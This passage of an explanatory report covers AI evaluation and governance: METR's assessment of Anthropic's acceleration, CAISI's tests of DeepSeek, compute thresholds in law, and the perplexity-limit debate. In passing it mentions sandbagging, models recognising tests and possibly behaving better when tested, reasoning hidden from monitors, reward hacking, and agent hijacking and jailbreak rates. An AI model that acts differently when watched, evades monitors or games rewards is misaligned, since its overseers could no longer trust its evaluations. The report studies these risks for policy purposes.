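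Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted in January 2025 that not disclosing OpenAI's role earlier had been a mistake. Epoch's contract had barred it from doing so until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back, and had agreed not to train on the material.

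No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. Epoch later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%, but OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

The 50 held-back problems allow a partial check, since a model that had memorised solutions to the other problems should do worse on these. But for a score of 25% on 50 problems, the 95% interval extends 12 points in each direction, so the comparison would reveal only a large advantage. The late disclosure damaged trust more than any score did, because people who had relied on Epoch's independence learned that they had been missing an important fact.

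### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest investigation of a developer so far was into whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which public tests cannot measure well. For an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's staff saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it was published without redactions.

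In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it would let outsiders examine material relevant to safety and report their conclusions, because some of it was too commercially sensitive or too useful to malicious actors to publish. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

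The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

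According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used scores that Anthropic gave it for the company's unreleased models. METR did not test the models itself and had not asked to.

### About twice the earlier pace

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI. Progress by Anthropic's models on this scale roughly follows a straight line, so METR compared the slope before and after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year. METR puts this at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate must have been about 15 points a year.

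METR's overall estimate also draws on evidence that it could not publish. These are its main figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

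The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, there would be hardly any acceleration.

The result also depends on the period METR used for comparison, because Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year, for example, 29 points would be only 1.6 times as fast. A slow earlier period might also help explain the lower figure for all developers, although Bot Mutiny reports that METR raised another possible explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

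METR also tried to work out how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In its interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its programmer trial is a good reason to be wary of such self-reports.

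Others quickly built on the 80% guess. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this number is to take 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Both the 80% and the doubling are uncertain judgements that readers cannot check.

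### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up.

METR was free to state its broadest conclusions and to say where they depended on something it could not show. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. In an interview that dprkay quotes, one of them gave a favoured explanation that appears in the report only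 as "[redacted non-AI factor]", which readers would need to know to judge METR's 80% figure.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions because the details could show other labs how to speed up their AI research. This concern is reasonable, since a method that works at Anthropic would presumably be valuable elsewhere. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any good evidence about the causes of acceleration, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

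Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published six weeks before the assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra explained why this kind of secrecy is a problem. Outsiders usually have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but she argues that they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on hard scientific questions, rather than also having to trust the evaluator's judgement. Publishing the evidence also helps people spot evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the companies they examine.

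Even Cotra had only the redacted public version of the assessment when she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

### Outsiders redraw the graph

METR published a graph of AECI scores, and outsiders tried other ways of fitting trend lines to them. They mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic had sped up or had made a single large jump with Claude Mythos Preview, a new and much stronger type of model. Progress could continue at the old pace after a jump, whereas a steeper line would mean that each year now brings more progress than before.

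Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that the public models alone could support the jump but that the unreleased models on METR's graph rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

dprkay tried a combination of the two explanations. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fitted the data quite well. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached roughly double only recently, but also allows that the whole pattern could be noise, because the error bars are so large.

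These readings agree that something changed, but the data points that best distinguish between them come from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Epoch AI can look for acceleration in public models, and it found strong evidence of it in three of the four capability measures it studied. It attributed this to reasoning models, so the finding supports the idea that progress can speed up but does not confirm METR's explanation of what happened at Anthropic.

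### Anthropic's August report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

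The public wording was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR thought it understated the acceleration and that "roughly 2" would have told readers more. Nobody outside the company could have known how close the estimate was to 2 without access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

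### American tests of Chinese models

Governments can pay for their own evaluations, but they also have interests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main results:

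| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average at a similar level of performance |
| Hijacking of agents | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, US models 8% |
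| Political narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST calls the center a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused NIST in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) of turning open science into a security scare.

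NIST reported the hijacking result as a ratio, and 12 times could mean 12% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%, a difference that would matter to a business. The cost figure comes from one American model, but NIST claims in its heading that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable US models in general. The list of findings also has no matching measure of whether American models repeat their own government's narratives. These objections don't undermine the main capability result, since independent rankings of the time, such as the Artificial Analysis index, also put GPT-5 ahead of DeepSeek's V3.1.

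The objections to the wording are stronger. Lutnick drew a conclusion about foreign AI from three models made by one company. A model that is easy to hijack is a risk to whoever uses it, but this does not show that its developer made it that way on purpose. Critics could accept every number in the table and still reject the words "dominates" and "adversary AI". People who distrust the US government may dismiss the numbers along with the wording, even though anyone can check many of them by downloading DeepSeek's models and running the public benchmarks.

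CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It found that each was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the best American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimates that V4 Pro is about eight months behind. This claim is more useful than "dominates" because a Chinese laboratory could test it by comparing V4 Pro with American models released eight months earlier.

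### How to convince someone who distrusts the tester

Publishing all the tasks, code and answers is the simplest way to let people who distrust a result check it. But the published material can end up in the training data of later models, which gradually makes the benchmark useless. Rerunning an old test also requires the old model, which the company may have withdrawn.

Keeping the tasks secret protects them, but then everyone has to trust whoever holds them. NIST has announced a program that will give researchers a sequestered environment for evaluation. This works best for models the tester can download. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. The tester can at least publish a digital fingerprint of the task file before the test, so that anyone who later sees the file can confirm it hasn't changed.

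Rivals could also write a test together. Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one each write half of the tasks, agree on the harness and the scoring, and both run all the models. If DeepSeek trails by the same amount on both halves, a biased choice of tasks becomes an unlikely explanation. If it trails only on the American half, the two sides know to examine the differences between the halves. Each side would have to show its tasks to the other, and the models could easily be out of date before the two sides agreed on the rules. The UK and the US already run joint tests, but they are allies, so their agreement would do less to persuade China.

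None of these methods could have answered METR's question about Anthropic, because the evidence was inside the company. Supervised access was the only option, and its value depends on the terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the more detailed terms that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

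A second team could also examine the same private evidence and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, which a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford to repeat. The bigger drawback would be letting more outsiders learn its secrets. Anthropic might prefer a second team with no ties to METR if it wants to convince critics like Gyges, but it would still be choosing its own examiners. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which would take that choice away from the company.

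## How do laws and company policies use evaluation results?

Laws and company policies usually apply evaluation results by setting a threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer must take steps such as testing the model further, publishing the results or holding back the release. A threshold can be based on what a model can do, but several laws base it on the amount of computing used to train the model, because that is much easier to measure.

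### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models) "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would take about 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 chips would take about a month.

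A developer can calculate this number before training ends, and the result does not depend on the prompt, the harness or whether the model performs below its ability. Under Article 52, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception.

Evaluations matter more for models below the compute threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

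The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the time, so regulators mainly need a ranking, which benchmarks are fairly good at providing. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes producing one by applying principal components analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to scores from a varied set of benchmarks. The analysis finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. Kearns suspected that the main factor in such data mostly reflects model size. A reasoning test with that problem would lack construct validity, but the problem matters less when the aim is only to find the leading models.

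The drawback of a relative definition is that a model does not become safer when others overtake it, so one that could help a novice make a weapon last year still can. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or the software around them.

### What developers have to test

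Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

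Under the code, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define tiers in terms of what a model can do, then test whether their model has reached them. They must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a real attacker could, and guard against sandbagging. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. Signatories are also asked to estimate when their models will reach the next tier.

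These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. It can now demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
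|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
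| Status in December 2026 | Fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Neither state sets a score that a model has to reach. In California, a large developer chooses its own capability thresholds, publishes them and explains how it tests for them. When it releases a new model above the computing threshold, it has to summarise the test results and say how much outsiders were involved in the testing. It could publish a worrying result and still release the model if its own framework allowed that. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

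The American threshold may already be too high to cover some leading models. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed this to better training methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

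A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. Still, if training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in one year would take about a tenth of that two years later. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and McCandlish expects this would affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

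### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The largest developers also have safety policies built around capability thresholds. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Under such a policy, a company promises, for instance, not to release a model that can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place.

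In practice, evaluation results are rarely clear-cut. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not established that it had. This was a reasonable response to the difficulty of proving that a model cannot do something, and it meant that the company took on a duty because its tests were inconclusive.

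In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days before the filing, METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

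### What testing adds to a forecast

Future models can't be tested yet, so forecasts about them have to start from measurements of existing ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Checking the ratings could settle a dispute over the 26% figure, but not one over whether the growth will continue.

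Later tests can also show whether a forecast was right, if it gave a number and a date. Figures Anthropic released in December provide a rough example. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, an unreleased Anthropic model from August scored 175.8 on the company's version of the ECI. At 29 points a year, the recent pace on the graph in METR's assessment, the expected score for November was about 183. The unreleased November model scored 186.3. One comparison proves little because each score has a wide margin of error, but a year of comparisons would be informative.

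Letting forecasts trigger duties makes sense because safeguards can take months to build, and a company that waits for a test to confirm the danger may have a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready. The drawback is that the company chooses the forecast's assumptions. Anthropic's forecast brought it extra duties, which makes it more believable than a forecast that exempted it from duties. But a company may also benefit from reporting that its research is speeding up, since investors who read this in a securities filing may be pleased. Outsiders can't easily judge the forecast because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

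### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed thresholds that all the leading developers would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a measure.

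Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage that the model has not seen and records, for each word, the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the passage has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. For n words the formula is:

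perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The loss in this example is ln 4, or about 1.39. Pretraining loss is the loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and before any reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that most of what AI can do comes from its skill at prediction and that other techniques mostly put that skill to use. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also favors the measure because it covers a wide range of abilities in a single number, does not saturate as ordinary benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

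Earlier research gives this some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes did about equally well on a range of tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point. But all these models were trained on the same data and divided text in the same way, which is not true of models from rival companies.

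OpenAI also published its own models' losses, which were 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Another drop equal to the gap between those two models would bring OpenAI's loss to 0.703, just above that range.

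Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, in which developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. However, nobody has yet agreed on the limit or the milestone.

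Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose a second model also gives the three-word passage a total probability of 1/64 but splits it into six tokens. Its perplexity per token is the sixth root of 64, which is 2. That is half the first model's perplexity, even though both models predicted the passage equally well. The published figures are even further apart. Anthropic gives a loss of 0.313 for its first Claude model, from 2023, which would make it look far better than GPT-6.2 Astra if readers assumed the two scales were the same. An outside body could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

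### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's model losses in return and called the measure an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit.

The most obvious is that pretraining loss ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

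| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

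Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should, such as by changing how quickly learning slows down at the end of pretraining or by training the model partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. Neither has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't care about its pretraining loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so a single "zebra" in the test makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick but might struggle with subtler ones, since companies also have honest reasons to change their training methods. Larsen and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the training code and data, and giving a suspect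 model extra training to reveal any ability the company has hidden.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models in an automated audit, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2, which suggests that better pretraining may make models easier to align. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

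The two companies disagree much less about the numbers than about what to conclude from them. Kaplan's best example against OpenAI's measure comes from OpenAI's own graph. Pachocki worries that models with better pretraining will do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk. The companies could test which risk is greater by training pairs of models to the same overall capability, one with more pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning, and comparing how often each misbehaves and how often monitors detect it.

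Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could jump ahead as soon as someone lifted or broke the limit. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because even a temporary delay would provide more time. They would also like to limit research into training methods. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning but combine it with overall capability, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

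### Who has to prove what

The same evaluation can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has to prove their case. Altman and Brockman would make developers show that their safeguards are adequate. A draft US bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026 put the burden of proof on the government. TNW reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

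Active Site's trial with laboratory novices shows why it matters who has the burden of proof. The trial's estimate of how models affected the novices' chance of success ranged from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. If a developer has to prove that a model is safe, a result that uncertain could keep the model off the market. If the government has to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, the same result is almost useless as evidence. Even a clear result might not be enough for the government, because a capability test can show that a model could help with an attack but not that anyone is about to carry one out.

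The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Licensing could set minimum standards of skill and independence, similar to those for financial auditors that Gyges wants METR to meet. But licensing could also keep out small research groups, which have found many of the flaws in existing tests. Without it, though, a developer can look for a lenient evaluator, and weak testing is especially harmful when a court needs strong evidence before it can act.

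### When companies want low scores

Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Developers want high scores for advertising, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, but low scores when a high one would bring new duties. Low scores are easier to get. A company can use a mediocre harness or give up after a few attempts without reporting anything false. If a law imposed duties at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI could avoid them by reporting GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and leaving out its 99.9%.

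Kaplan thinks a broad measure such as the ECI is harder for a company to lower deliberately than pretraining loss, because the company would have to make its product worse or lie about its performance. If it gave regulators a low score and customers a high one, somebody would notice. This suggests tying duties to scores that companies also need to sell their models.

That protection is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, since it has no customers to impress with them. These models can also be the company's strongest. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher than the best model Anthropic had released. Kaplan relies on outside evaluators working inside the company to check such models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Anthropic also suggests waiting some days after training a new internal model before using it for AI research,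 to leave time for testing.

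## Can official scientific reports supply an agreed account?

Few legislators have time to read system cards or work out why the same model has two different scores. Governments have therefore asked panels of scientists to combine the scattered results into one account. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which resulted from a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed there to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI.

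### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and leads a team of over 30 writers. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the drafts but did not control the text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also sent comments. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can back its account without committing to any law.

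The report's contributors come from opposing sides of the AI debate. Its writers include Sayash Kapoor, the sceptic who welcomed METR's more creative tests, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might rapidly speed up its own development. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity, is a senior adviser. When people who disagree this much leave a claim about AI's abilities in the report, readers on either side have some reason to trust it. But a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, even Bengio's, so readers cannot assume that Kapoor or Hinton agrees with a particular sentence.

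The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, which China, the UK and the EU supported. The report had American expertise, since many of its writers work at American universities. But the US government has not accepted it as a common account, and the US produces most of the leading models. The US government does care about testing. In *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report that it asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments.

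### Five things AI could not do

Bengio and colleagues list five things that most experts agree AI can do, such as hold a fluent conversation in many languages and solve graduate-level, exam-style science problems, and five that most experts agree it cannot do. Both lists use evidence published before December 2025, so they were a year old by December 2026.

For comparison, the UN's scientific panel on AI gave a newer list of the main remaining limitations in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

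| What AI could not do, according to the Safety Report | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Carry out projects lasting several days on its own | Overtaken for well-specified software tasks, but not for most freelance projects |
| Solve maths and science problems that need new insight | Overtaken in mathematics |
| Write without false statements, with very high reliability | Still a limitation on the UN panel's list |
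| Do useful physical work, such as housework | Still a limitation on the UN panel's list |
| Perform as well in languages with little presence online | Still a limitation on the UN panel's list |

The UN panel still listed complex, multi-step projects as well, but not mathematics. By then, Hiscott and colleagues had reported the solution of a long-open mathematical problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The limit on new insight was already questionable in February. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues credit AI systems with discovering algorithms more efficient than long-standing human ones, though they attribute such advances largely to how researchers built the models into larger systems.

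Numbers went out of date even faster. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, which matches METR's August 2025 estimate for GPT-5. In the month the report came out, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Bengio and colleagues also projected that, at the current rate, AI would complete well-specified software tasks lasting several days by 2030. Leading models reached that point in 2026 on METR's tasks, at a 50% success rate.

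Their warning about an "evaluation gap" has held up better. They argue that tests often overstate how useful AI is in practice, because many are old, narrow or contaminated. In one study they cite, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to do a lot of work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. They also note that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The later results from freelance projects and from OpenAI's staff fit this warning well.

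But some of the evidence for the gap is also out of date. Bengio and colleagues cite METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down, but METR's update that same February suggested that newer tools speed them up. An official report can therefore repeat the mistake Bowman complained about, even when its authors are careful about dates.

### How the report records disagreement

Bengio and colleagues mostly record disagreement by describing the competing views. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset the ones that AI eliminates, while others expect much lower employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues find little expert consensus on progress up to 2030 and present four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The scenarios range from stagnation to faster improvement.

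This is fair to both sides, but readers can't see how many experts hold each view. "Most experts agree" could mean 55% or 95%, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the statement. A short, anonymous survey of the contributors would be an easy way to fix this, and it would also show which statements about current abilities have nearly everyone's support.

### Rating AI on human abilities

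The OECD has tried to summarise AI's abilities in a form that policymakers can compare with people's. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, cover nine human abilities: language, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (including about one's own thinking), learning and memory, social interaction, vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Each has a five-level scale leading towards full human equivalence. The OECD spent five years developing the indicators, with 32 experts writing the technical chapters and another 25 reviewing them.

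The OECD put AI at level 3 on the language scale. A system at that level reliably handles meaning in text, speech and images, and works in many languages, but it struggles with analytical reasoning and makes things up. The experts compare published evidence with these level descriptions and choose the one that fits best.

Experts can use this method where no good benchmark exists, as is often the case for social interaction or creativity. Its levels are also easier for a finance minister to understand than an ECI of 150. But each level combines several skills. Suppose a new model is excellent at analytical reasoning but still makes things up. The committee could leave it at level 3 and hide the improvement, or raise it to level 4 and hide the remaining fault.

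A committee is also slow. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* calls the ratings a beta version, acknowledges that they needed updating to reflect the systems of 2025, and promises new scales for early 2026. Meanwhile, another OECD paper (2026) has already mapped the indicators to occupations to show which jobs are most exposed to language systems and which to robots. If such a study uses old ratings, it will underestimate how exposed jobs are.

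The OECD could update its ratings faster by using a language model to apply written rubrics, as ADeLe does. Its committee would still write the descriptions and settle difficult cases, while models would propose new ratings each month. People would need to check a sample of those ratings, since the Center for AI Safety's AI judges badly overrated a new model's freelance work.

### How much evidence should a law require?

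Even with an up-to-date report, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They may adopt ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they have it.

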